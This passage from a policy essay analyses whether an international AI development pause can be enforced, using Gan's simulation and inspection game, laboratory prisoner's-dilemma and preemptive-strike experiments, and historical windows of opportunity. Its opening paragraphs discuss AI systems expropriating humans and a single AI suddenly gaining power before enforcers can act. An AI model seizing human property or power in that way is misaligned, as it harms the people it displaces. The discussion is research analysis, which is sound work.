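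Assadi argues that the removal of the Cherokees hurt Americans because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers, which worsened later wars. But white landowners had little reason to conclude that the government would take their farms next. A powerful group can apparently rob outsiders without losing confidence in its own property rights, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

Gradual change could make it harder for AIs to treat humans as outsiders. If many kinds of AI spend years working in companies alongside humans, holding shares in the same firms and relying on the same courts, they could not easily take human property without putting their own at risk. Conflicts might also arise between mixed groups of humans and AIs instead of between all humans and all AIs. Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters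 human society, because there would be no time to build these connections.

Being useful would give humans some protection. Salib notes that Guatemala could not stop the United States from seizing its natural resources, but the United States has reason to trade instead because war is costly and Guatemala is willing to trade. This reply holds only if trading with humans remains worth more to AIs than conquering them. Assadi's argument does not depend on that premise, but it assumes that power stays dispersed among AIs that cannot safely agree to exclude humans. The objection succeeds if one AI becomes dominant or if several can safely make that agreement.

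Power also has to stay dispersed long enough for other AIs to enforce the law. AI enforcers might shorten the enforcement delay by investigating and responding much faster than governments. But if one AI suddenly gained a lead in power, the enforcers could still be too late, and those able to stop it might prefer to take a share of what it had stolen.

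## Simulation: an AI pause in which the time to respond shrinks

Most of the theoretical models leave the length of the response window unspecified. Gan instead derives it from a simulation of AI development in which two countries pause with the follower about six months behind the leader. The leader has as long to respond to a secret breakout as the follower needs to catch up. That time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply and the gap between them stays the same.

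### How the follower makes progress

The simulation covers takeoff, which lasts 18 months for the leader at full speed. Compute, meaning chips and the data centers and electricity that run them, doubles every six months regardless of what the countries agree to. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so a country's research capacity doubles every year.

The follower advances by doing its own research, which gets faster as its compute grows, and by picking up methods from the leader. Gan calls the second process diffusion, and it closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. At the start of the pause, diffusion would supply 81 percent of a cheating follower's progress. The follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be if the leader kept only 1.7 percent of its compute.

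Diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A six-month lead therefore lasts longer than six months once the leader stops. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the follower always gains 1 point a month from its own research, gains another 3.9 from diffusion at first, and is 29.5 points behind. At 4.9 points a month, it would catch up in six months. But after six months it has gained only about 20 points and its speed has fallen to about 2 points a month, so the rest takes another six months. If u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, then

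catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

This equals 2 when u is 3.9.

Nobody has measured diffusion directly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculated how much copying would make these two estimates consistent. In the constant-speed version, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58 percent if it is eight.

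### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, neither country's best model improves, so an inspector who compared them would notice no change. Compute keeps growing, however. A follower that breaks out after one year has twice the research capacity it had at the start, and after two years four times as much. Diffusion does not speed up, because it depends only on the gap, but the added research capacity cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

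Gan proves that, whatever the particular numbers, catch-up time keeps falling toward zero as long as both frontiers stand still and the follower's research capacity keeps growing.

Longer pauses are also much safer if both countries comply. In the simulation, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers this to 27 percent if it lasts 12 months, 7 percent if it lasts 24 and 2.3 percent if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If it cannot, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

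Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) described the same mechanism a few months earlier, in a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan. The "dry tinder" is the compute that builds up while the countries hold back software progress. If the agreement broke down, that compute would make AI development much faster. The AI Futures Project raises the same concern.

### How much inspection is enough to deter a breakout

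Gan's game gives each country 1 point for surviving and 4 for having full strategic control, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if neither country advances, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
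|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Inspectors discover a secret program at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A defector they catch in time ends up in a race, because its rival prefers racing (1.0) to waiting (0.6). Deterrence therefore requires

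3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the inspection needed.

The countries also have to be willing to pay for the inspections, which cost each of them 27m. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 points more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that at month 18.9:

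| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, enough inspection could still deter a breakout. But after paying for that inspection, each country would get 0.70 from the pause and 1.0 from a race, so both would refuse. The agreement fails although nobody has cheated and the follower is no closer to the leader than on the first day. Even before month 18.9, racing is also an equilibrium, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

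### Why a deterred breakout could still succeed

Deterrence in this model requires little inspection. At the start of the pause, inspectors working at the minimum level needed to deter cheating have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program within the 12-month window, and they take an average of 31 months to find one. The follower still complies because cheating gives it a 68 percent chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of a payoff of 1.0. The average is 2.5, which is no more than it gets by pausing.

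If the follower attempts a breakout anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness if inspectors have misjudged what the follower wants. For example, if it values control at 5 points instead of 4, pausing is worth 2.95 to it and a breakout 3.14, so the same inspections no longer deter it, and it will probably win.

Preventing a breakout takes much more inspection than deterring one. To cut the chance of success to 10 percent, inspectors would need 2.3/w findings a month, or 0.19 at the start of the pause. That is six times the deterrent level and would use up 5.2 points per country, while each gains only 1.5 from cooperating. Even if both countries put their entire gain into inspections, a breakout at the start would succeed 51 percent of the time. Inspections would have to use less than 8 points per unit, down from 27, before the countries would accept enough of them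 to hold that chance to 10 percent.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the countries can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
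| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |

The main example assumes that the leader restarts as soon as it learns of a breach. Each month of response lag shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month per month of the pause. A lag of more than 5.1 months would rule out the agreement from the start, since subtracting 5.1 from the initial 12 months leaves 6.9 months, which is the critical window.

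Under matched safety research, the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's example, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting, and the countries are willing to pay for more inspection. Together, these effects reduce the critical window to 5.44 months, although the follower still catches up just as fast. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of inspections by more than 27 percent.

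If the leader has a larger share of control, the agreement is shorter because the follower gains less from cooperating. This smaller gain makes a breakout more tempting to the follower and inspections less worthwhile.

The only sanction in the game is to restart and race. A harsher sanction would help if the other side carried it out. If a defector caught in time ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months and the agreement could last past month 30. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on a similar threat, the mutual destruction of data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would carry it out, because it would lose its own data centers too, whereas it would keep them if it raced.

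### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower depends heavily on copying, which helps the leader because copying slows down as the follower gets close. A follower that relies more on its own research doesn't slow down in this way and benefits more from growing compute.

Gan keeps the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed but reduces the share of progress that comes from diffusion. When diffusion supplies 41 percent of progress, the follower catches up in 7.6 months at the start of the pause, and the countries can sustain the agreement only until month 2.5. With no diffusion, it catches up in 6.0 months at the start, which is too fast for the countries to sustain the agreement even then. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much inspection as in the main example.

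Between countries with equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the defector ahead, so whether the pause can hold depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If the defector needs a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress, the countries can sustain the pause until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement cannot start at the baseline inspection cost. It can start at half that cost, but by Gan's formula it lasts only about 11 months.

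*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project plan that inspired the model, might produce this harder case. In the plan, countries make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so a six-month lead could be gone before the pause begins.

### Whether the leader would restart

The game's payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, half the simulated figure. If Gan uses the simulated 80 percent instead, a race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the leader. Waiting subtracts only 0.2 from its payoff and gives at least the same chance of survival, so waiting is worth at least 0. The leader would therefore rather let the follower win than restart, and no amount of inspection can make its threat to restart believable.

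Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes the better choice, and the countries can then sustain cooperation until month 10.4. But the agreement first has to last through half a year in which the follower can expect no response if it defects.

The problem remains when full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75. The leader would restart from the first day, and both countries have less reason to avoid a race, so they will pay for less inspection. At the baseline cost, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, and at half the cost it lasts until month 5.3.

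In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, retaliation also stopped being credible at a high enough hazard, but by then the hazard deterred the defector too. In Gan's game, the hazard may not deter the defector, because a country that advances alone gets all of the control and may face less danger than two racing countries. A breakout can therefore still be attractive when responding to it has become too risky.

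### How far to trust the numbers

Gan calibrated the simulation by choosing parameters that reproduce certain targets, including an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent risk, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. All of these targets come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the takeoff length and the risk "for the sake of example". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) likewise describes the scenario as resting on that group's judgments instead of estimated parameters. Because Gan chose the parameters to match these numbers, the simulation's agreement with them is not evidence that they are right.

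A calibrated simulation can still show what a set of beliefs implies and which inputs matter. Someone who accepts the 12-month catch-up time and expects compute to keep growing, for example, should not expect a fixed inspection standard to work for the whole pause. Doubling the length of takeoff moves the last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1, though Gan keeps the six-month lead and the initial 12-month catch-up time the same in both versions.

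But the date itself is weak evidence of how long a real agreement would last, because it depends on payoffs and an inspection cost that Gan chose for illustration, as well as on the catch-up time. With that cost doubled or halved, the answer ranges from "never" to nearly the end of the three-year pause.

Compute growth is another weak point in using Gan's model to test the AI Futures Project's plan. In the model, compute doubles every six months, or grows by a factor of 4 a year, which matches how fast the compute used to train AI models has grown since the early 2010s. The plan, as Forethought quotes it, has the world's compute growing by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. If compute doubled every 18 months, near the middle of the plan's range, Gan's equations would put the last supportable date roughly three to five and a half years into a long enough pause, depending on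 how strongly research speed responds to compute and whether the other parameters are refitted. The plan's pause lasts five years, so the decline might hardly matter.

However, the 12-month starting point is an estimate for 2026, not 2035. Forethought expects compute to grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 alone, and cites an estimate that each tenfold increase makes AI progress about five times as fast. Gan's square-root relationship implies that progress would be 3.2 times as fast. If a follower had built up that much compute before the pause, the window could be far shorter than 12 months when the pause began.

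The model's most questionable assumption is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the leader's paused frontier, even though a leader that restarts on schedule still finishes first. If winning requires finishing first, the follower's breakout isn't decisive. The danger is then a secret breakout by the leader, so the leader is the country that most needs watching. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to such a breakout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a breakout succeeds only by completing the whole takeoff, the time to respond still runs out, and Gan's formula gives a last date of month 22.8.

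Several simplifications make the agreement look easier to enforce than it would be. Every finding is true and public, so nobody has to deal with a false alarm or argue about the evidence. Inspections cost money but reveal no military secrets. Compute grows at a fixed rate, although a government planning a breakout could buy extra chips during the pause. But Gan also solves the game for one review of the agreement at a time, which leaves out the value of a continuing relationship. In the repeated games, that value can make cooperation easier to sustain.

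### Keeping the window open

A shorter pause can end before the time to respond becomes too short. In a 24-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after about month 17 cannot catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. By month 18.9, when inspections would become too expensive, it is already too late for the follower to overtake. On these numbers, any pause of up to about 26 months avoids the problem. The follower could still cheat to narrow the leader's lead, but the game does not include that gain. Renewing the pause would also bring the problem back, because compute would have kept growing.

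The countries could instead limit compute. If compute stopped growing and nothing else in the simulation changed, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up at any point in the pause. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 LessWrong post, proposes defining a pause by how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to reach dangerous capabilities. It recommends two to three years, to leave at least one year if the estimate is wrong. If better algorithms leaked, regulators would restore the margin by lowering the limit on chips or ordering companies to destroy their most capable models.

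A freeze on compute would have drawbacks that Gan's model leaves out. In the model, safety research depends on its share of compute, not the total, so extra chips don't improve safety. Forethought thinks that raising capabilities with more compute is probably safer than raising them with new software, partly because larger models can reason in ways that people can read. New software is also more likely than new hardware to leak to secret projects. Forethought still leans toward freezing hardware first, because governments could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centers.

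## Laboratory experiments on reaction time and first strikes

Theories predict anything from constant defection to constant cooperation in games that have a known end and let players respond quickly. Economists have tested these predictions by paying students to play games that last about a minute. Psychologists have studied a game in which the first player to press a button disarms the other, who then cannot respond.

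### Sixty seconds of the prisoner's dilemma

Friedman and Oprea recruited undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who earned about $17.50 on average. In the main sessions, each subject played 32 games of 60 seconds, with a new anonymous partner every time.

In the continuous version, 38 subjects could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and each saw the other's choice almost immediately. A second version divided the minute into eight subperiods of 7.5 seconds, and subjects saw the other player's choice only at the end of each. In the one-shot version, they saw it only when the minute was over. Potential earnings were the same in all three, so the versions differed only in how soon a player could respond.

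Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points, and cooperating with a defector paid 0. The other two payoffs varied. The last three columns show the median share of the game that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, from the 13th game on:

| Defecting alone | Mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
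| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered a lot with eight subperiods but little in continuous time, where a defector had almost no time to profit. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, about 1 percent of the game, and defecting nearly always gained less than a cent before the next switch. Most pairs were cooperating within five seconds and kept cooperating until the last few seconds.

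The punishments were much milder than grim trigger. After a defection earlier than the last ten seconds, the defector returned to cooperation on its own in 82 percent of cases, and the other player made the first move back to cooperation in another 16 percent. Forgiving a defection does little harm when both players can return to where they started. Forgiving a developer that kept whatever progress it had made during the breach would be riskier.

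Three further sessions divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods, with payoffs of 18 and 4. Cooperation never developed with two or four subperiods. With more, it rose almost linearly as the subperiods got shorter, and with one-second subperiods it came close to its level in continuous time.

Friedman and Oprea had predicted this line by adapting Radner's argument that cooperating until the other player stops is never far from the best plan. Let x be the payoff from defecting alone, y the payoff from mutual defection, and τ the reaction time as a share of the game. If players tolerate the small loss that the cooperative plan can involve, and the times at which they plan to stop cooperating are spread evenly over the range where stopping early does at least as well as this plan, the median share of cooperation is

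1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y)

With payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula predicts that cooperation falls by about 4 percentage points for each 1 percent of the game added to the reaction time, reaching zero at a lag of 24 percent. With payoffs of 18 and 8, it reaches zero at a lag of only 8 percent, so a reaction time of an eighth of the game was too long to sustain cooperation. The formula describes one of many possible approximate equilibria, and its prediction was 16 percentage points too low for the payoffs that made cooperation easiest with eight subperiods. But it also fit the later sessions, which Friedman and Oprea ran to test it.

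A one-year enforcement delay is 20 percent of a five-year pause. At that ratio, the formula would give between zero and 34 percent cooperation, depending on which of the four sets of payoffs applied. The analogy is loose, since governments have other dealings with each other and can renew a pause. But it shows that "fast" in these experiments means fast relative to the length of the whole game, so a delay of a few months might count as fast in a long agreement but not in a short one.

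### When nobody knows how long the game will last

Friedman and Oprea's subjects could see how much time was left, whereas AI developers don't know when their contest will end. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared games with fixed and random endings, using 240 subjects, mostly students at the University of Bologna. Each subject played 23 games, each against a different partner, and could change action about six times a second. Players each earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and 0 when both defected, while a lone defector gained 2 points a second and the other player lost 2.

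The first four groups had 48 subjects each. This table shows how much of the time they cooperated:

| Length of game | Ending | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Fixed | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| 60 seconds on average | Random | 66.9% | 84.8% |
| 20 seconds | Fixed | 63.3% | 79.2% |
| 20 seconds on average | Random | 52.3% | 47.0% |

Pairs knew when each game would end and stopped cooperating shortly before then, but they stopped later as they gained experience, so cooperation did not unravel. In the 60-second games, the final break in cooperation came on average 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7.1 seconds before it in the last five. In earlier experiments with separate rounds, subjects had learned to defect sooner.

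The last row is surprising because a random ending should make cooperation easier to sustain, or at least no harder. Bigoni and colleagues think subjects learned more slowly in the short random games. A player who cooperated at first took about 1.6 seconds to respond to a partner who defected from the start, so the defector gained about 3.2 points and then nothing. Two cooperators each needed 3.2 seconds to earn as much. At the odds Bigoni and colleagues used, about 15 percent of the short random games would end in less than 3.2 seconds. Defection earned more in those games, and some subjects apparently concluded, wrongly, that it was the better strategy overall.

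A fifth group of 48 played games of the same lengths as the short random ones, but the screen showed each length in advance. Their mean cooperation was 57.1 percent, between the means of the other two short treatments, and they cooperated more in games they knew would be longer. So both the very short games and uncertainty about their length seem to have reduced cooperation.

An agreement could suffer similarly if its members thought a breakthrough might end it before they benefited from restraint. In the experiment, however, the random ending affected both players equally, and neither could make it come sooner by defecting. Bigoni and colleagues also warn that cooperation might weaken or disappear if players could not observe each other perfectly. Members of an agreement would face this problem if some of them developed AI in secret.

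### Varying the lag itself

Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, studied a game that is closer to a race for a lasting lead. Two players each decide when to enter a market, and neither can leave after entering. They do best together if both wait to enter until 40 percent of the game has passed, when each gets 36 points. If both enter at the start, each gets 20.

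A player who enters first earns more the longer the other takes to follow. In one example from the instructions to subjects, if the second player followed after 5 seconds, the first would get about 38 points and the second about 20. If the second followed after 10 seconds, they would get about 50 and 18. Following later does not make up the loss, because the slower player keeps earning at a lower rate for the rest of the game.

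Calford (2016), a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the study, reports that 274 people took part at the University of British Columbia, playing 30 games each and earning $26.68 on average. They needed about half a second to react. Since the experimenters could not change people's reflexes, they varied the length of the game, using 10, 60 and 280 seconds. In another version, the software stopped the clock for five seconds as soon as one player entered. If the other player entered during the pause, both entries counted as simultaneous.

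The third column below shows how much a player would gain by entering one reaction time before a rival who planned to wait until the 40 percent mark. It comes from putting a half-second lag into the study's payoff formula. The last two columns give times as a percentage of the game.

| Game | Lag as share of game | Gain from entering early | Entering becomes the better bet | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
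| 10 seconds | 5% | 20 points | 0% | 2% |
| 60 seconds | 0.8% | 3.3 points | 20% | 19% |
| 280 seconds | 0.2% | 0.7 points | 31% | 33% |
| Clock stops | 0 | 0 | 40% | 39% |

Standard equilibrium theory predicts immediate entry in the first three rows, because even a tiny lag gives each player a reason to move slightly before the other. The prediction held in the 10-second game but not in the two longer ones. It also held in a version where players could act only at fixed intervals of 4 seconds, and nearly everyone entered at the first opportunity.

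Uncertainty about the other player explains the timing better. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to enter now or to wait until the 40 percent mark, entering becomes the better choice at the time shown in the fourth column. The median subject entered at almost exactly that time, although the researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results.

The experiment shows that a delay can destroy cooperation when it lets a defector keep some of its gain. It also shows that people can resist a small permanent gain, so the outlook is better than the strictest theory suggests. But the gain was small only because it grew in proportion to the lag, as a hidden lead does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The slower player could still enter and made money.

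Stopping the clock worked so well because the software stopped the defector too. An inspection agency could copy this by ordering all sides to halt while it investigates a suspected breach, but a country that was already cheating might ignore the order and extend its head start during the investigation.

In *Continuous vs. Discrete Time*, a summary of the study, Calford suggests that theories of instant reaction should suit high-frequency trading, where responses take a fraction of a second, and that theories with separate rounds should suit house negotiations, where a reply can take days. Most treaty enforcement looks more like house negotiations.

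### A strike that prevents any response

In the preemptive strike game, speed helps the attacker. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi designed the game for *Preemptive strike* (2013) to test whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. According to a follow-up study, *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), each player in the original experiment started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to press a button. The first to press it paid 100 yen to reduce the other's money by 1,000 yen, and the other could no longer strike back. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money.

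Almost half of the players struck. In a version where only one player had a working button, one person out of 26 pressed it. That group was small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most attackers were afraid of being attacked and not simply spiteful. Dividing the players into two groups by their taste in paintings made little difference, as 32 percent struck a member of the other group and 29 percent a member of their own.

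The follow-up tested 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each started with 1,000 yen (about $9 at the time), and a strike took 500 yen from the victim. Overall, 19.3 percent struck, again regardless of group. Among men, 30 percent struck, compared with 5 percent of women, so the overall rate depends heavily on the proportion of men and women in the sample.

Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes holding back as clearly the better choice and says players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to strike. But whether holding back is better depends on how many others strike. Let q be the chance that the other player tries to, and suppose that if both try, each is equally likely to be first. In the original game, the average losses in yen are:

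- **Waiting:** 1,000q
- **Striking:** 100(1 − q/2) + 1,000(q/2) = 100 + 450q

Striking costs less on average than holding back if q is above 18 percent. All the strike rates in the original two-sided games were higher than that, so a player who feared an attack and struck first was better off on average. In the follow-up, by the same calculation, the threshold is 33 percent, but the actual strike rate was 19.3 percent. Strikers lost about 139 yen on average, compared with about 97 yen for players who held back.

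This is Schelling's reciprocal fear with real money at stake. Smaller damage may have made the second group calmer by giving them less to fear. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the researchers ran the two experiments separately and shortened the time limit from 60 to 30 seconds.

Players who struck in these games could never end up with more than they started with. A state that disabled a rival's AI program might gain a great deal, so it could strike out of ambition as well as fear. But striking in the games was anonymous, cost almost nothing and always worked, and the victim had no allies or hidden weapons. The first difference would tend to make governments strike more often than the players did, and the others less often, so the strike rates can't be used to estimate how often governments would attack.

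Two bargaining experiments come closer to the commitment problems behind preventive war. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011), paid subjects divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. The outcomes were less efficient when the interaction was more likely to continue. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas 2014), fights affected the two sides' later positions, and subjects fought more when the future mattered more. Both results support the theoretical claim that patience can make peace less likely when today's winner keeps its advantage.

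### Speed and the ability to respond

The two groups of experiments are consistent with each other if quick reactions support cooperation only while the victim can still react. In the one-minute prisoner's dilemma, a cheated player could respond within a second and lost almost nothing. In the strike game, a player who had been struck could not respond, even with equally fast reflexes. Almost everyone who struck in the original experiment did so within the first second, so watching the other player for signs of danger would hardly have helped.

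Faster enforcement is valuable for an AI agreement if it comes before a lead becomes decisive, and the experiments offer some evidence that even a modest speedup can help. They offer much less evidence about how short the delay would have to be in practice. The subjects were mostly students playing for a few dollars, and they had dozens of practice games in which a mistake cost cents, whereas two governments might face the decision only once.

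In these experiments, a single student noticed the defection, judged it and responded in about half a second, while a government would divide those steps among many people. AI systems acting for governments or companies could respond at least as fast as the students, but these experiments don't show that they would be as forgiving.

None of these designs both varies the delay of a sanction and lets a defector put itself beyond punishment. Friedman and Oprea's game would do both if a player who defected for five seconds without a response could lock the other out and collect the defector's payoff until the end. The other player would see the defection in time to respond if the game had 15 subperiods of four seconds, but would always be too late if it had eight of 7.5 seconds. Cooperation might then collapse somewhere between those two speeds instead of falling steadily, in which case finding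 that a four-second delay was safe would be little evidence that a slightly longer one was too.

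## The historical record: did states use brief military advantages?

Students in the preemptive strike game risked a few dollars by waiting. Governments have faced the same kind of choice with armies, most often when they held a military advantage that was about to disappear. Political scientists call this a window of opportunity. An AI developer with a short head start would have such a window, as would a government that could stop a rival's AI program this year but not next year.

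### Counting wars that began in fear

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powderkeg Myth* (1995) that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), reports that Reiter found only three among the 67 wars since 1815: the First World War, the war between the United States and China in Korea, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Even in those three, Reiter added, fear of being attacked first was not enough to cause war.

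Van Evera replies that three major wars in 180 years is more than "almost never", and that hardly any war has a single cause. He leaves out Korea, where he thinks China saw a chance for a surprise attack and took it, but did not expect an American one. He adds Germany's attacks on Norway and the Low Countries in 1940, which Reiter excluded because Germany was already at war. He also adds the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 as a probable case. Both scholars count the First World War, Reiter because of Germany's mobilization and Van Evera because of Russia's mobilization and Germany's attack on Belgium.

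Van Evera thinks large first-strike advantages have also been rare, with a substantial one in perhaps four of the wars he discusses. A low count would be reassuring if states had often had such an advantage and declined to use it. With so few cases, the 4 percent figure is weak evidence of how dangerous a first-strike advantage is when one exists.

Preventive wars are more common. Adding them raises the share to between a fifth and a third of major interstate wars since Napoleon, depending on how one codes the cases. The share of windows of military advantage that led to war would be more useful than this share of wars.

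### Windows that states used and windows they let pass

In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow examined brief military advantages that states had not used. The article covers Germany before 1914, the United States early in the Cold War, and the Soviet Union in its dispute with China. Lebow argued that these states held back because leaders care about the total losses from a war, even one they expect to win, and dislike taking personal responsibility for starting it.

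Germany did not attack Russia in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. It went to war in 1914, when Russia had largely recovered. By then, German generals expected that a Russian military buildup, due for completion in 1917, would make victory impossible. Chancellor Bethmann-Hollweg later conceded that it had been, in a sense, a preventive war. The size of Germany's advantage apparently mattered less to its decision than the fear of losing that advantage.

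Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, makes a similar argument about wars in general. Military strength and alliances change all the time, but these changes lead to war mostly when leaders believe they have limited time to act. Paul puts the upper limit for this kind of pressure at roughly three years, after which the circumstances behind it have usually changed. A takeoff of 18 months would fit within that limit. However, Paul illustrates the argument with wars that happened, so we can't learn from it how often leaders felt such pressure and kept the peace.

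Van Evera makes the fullest case that windows cause war, and finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys. To test the claim, he studies three well-documented cases and asks whether leaders' behavior changed as their window opened and closed. He does not test whether wars are more common when windows are larger, because that would take an enormous amount of data on windows throughout history.

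The first case is Japan in 1941. Its navy had a brief lead over the American fleet in the Pacific, which new American ships would erase between 1942 and 1944. An American embargo would also exhaust Japan's oil reserves within two years. Japan's leaders set themselves deadlines of weeks and argued over whether they could spare one more day to think. They never seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against a country with about ten times its industrial power.

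In the second case, Germany from 1933 to 1945, each side had a temporary military advantage. Britain and France together outspent Germany on arms by about six to one in 1930 and two to one in 1933. A treaty forbade Germany to rearm, so Britain and France were enforcers with a large advantage over a defector, but they did not use it. Hitler encouraged their inaction by professing peace while Germany was weak. His propaganda minister, Goebbels, later said that France should have attacked in those years. Germany passed the two countries' combined spending in 1935 and spent twice their combined total in 1937 and 1938. In August 1939, as Britain and France were catching up, Hitler told his generals that conditions would be worse in two or three years, and Germany invaded Poland ten days later.

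Van Evera's third case, the United States from 1950 to 1954, ended without a preventive war, and he counts it as a failed prediction.

These cases are good evidence that windows affect what leaders do. But Van Evera picked the German and Japanese cases partly for the size of their windows, so the cases are a poor guide to how often windows lead to war. Britain and France's failure to use their window also suggests that a party defending an agreement may be slower to use an advantage than a party that wants to overturn the agreement.

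Many of the windows were also illusions. Van Evera names 13 that states tried to exploit, and judges that only three attempts succeeded: Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Israel's on Egypt in 1967 and the American-led war against Iraq in 1991. The ten failures include Germany's in 1914 and Japan's in 1941. He judges strictly and in hindsight, counting Germany's 1940 attack on France as a failure because Germany lost the war five years later, although the attack defeated France within weeks. But if leaders misjudge their advantages this often, a lead in AI could be dangerous even if it isn't decisive.

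### What the statistics add

Statistical studies can include the pairs of states that stayed at peace. But the theory concerns what leaders expect, and most data sets record only states' current strength. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) represented those expectations with a model that estimates each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

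This supports the bargaining theory of preventive war, but the risk of war can increase and still be small. If two states have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, a shift in power that made war five times as likely would raise that chance to 1 in 200. The estimate is also based on past shifts in power, so it is weak evidence of how states would respond to a much larger shift.

*Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) presents a model in which an unlikely but extreme shift in power is more dangerous than a likely but moderate one. That would be worrying for AI, because many people consider a decisive lead improbable, but it would be a large shift if it happened. The claim about extreme shifts remains theoretical, since the paper uses its data on major powers from 1816 to 1992 to test a different result, that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely.

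In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow later reached a more skeptical conclusion from a data set of wars since 1648. He found that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security, and far more often for standing. Some of his disagreement with Van Evera may come from how each interprets motives. A government that goes to war to stay a great power could be protecting its prestige or its safety, and its leaders may not separate the two.

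### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. This is the closest historical parallel to a country getting far ahead in a decisive technology.

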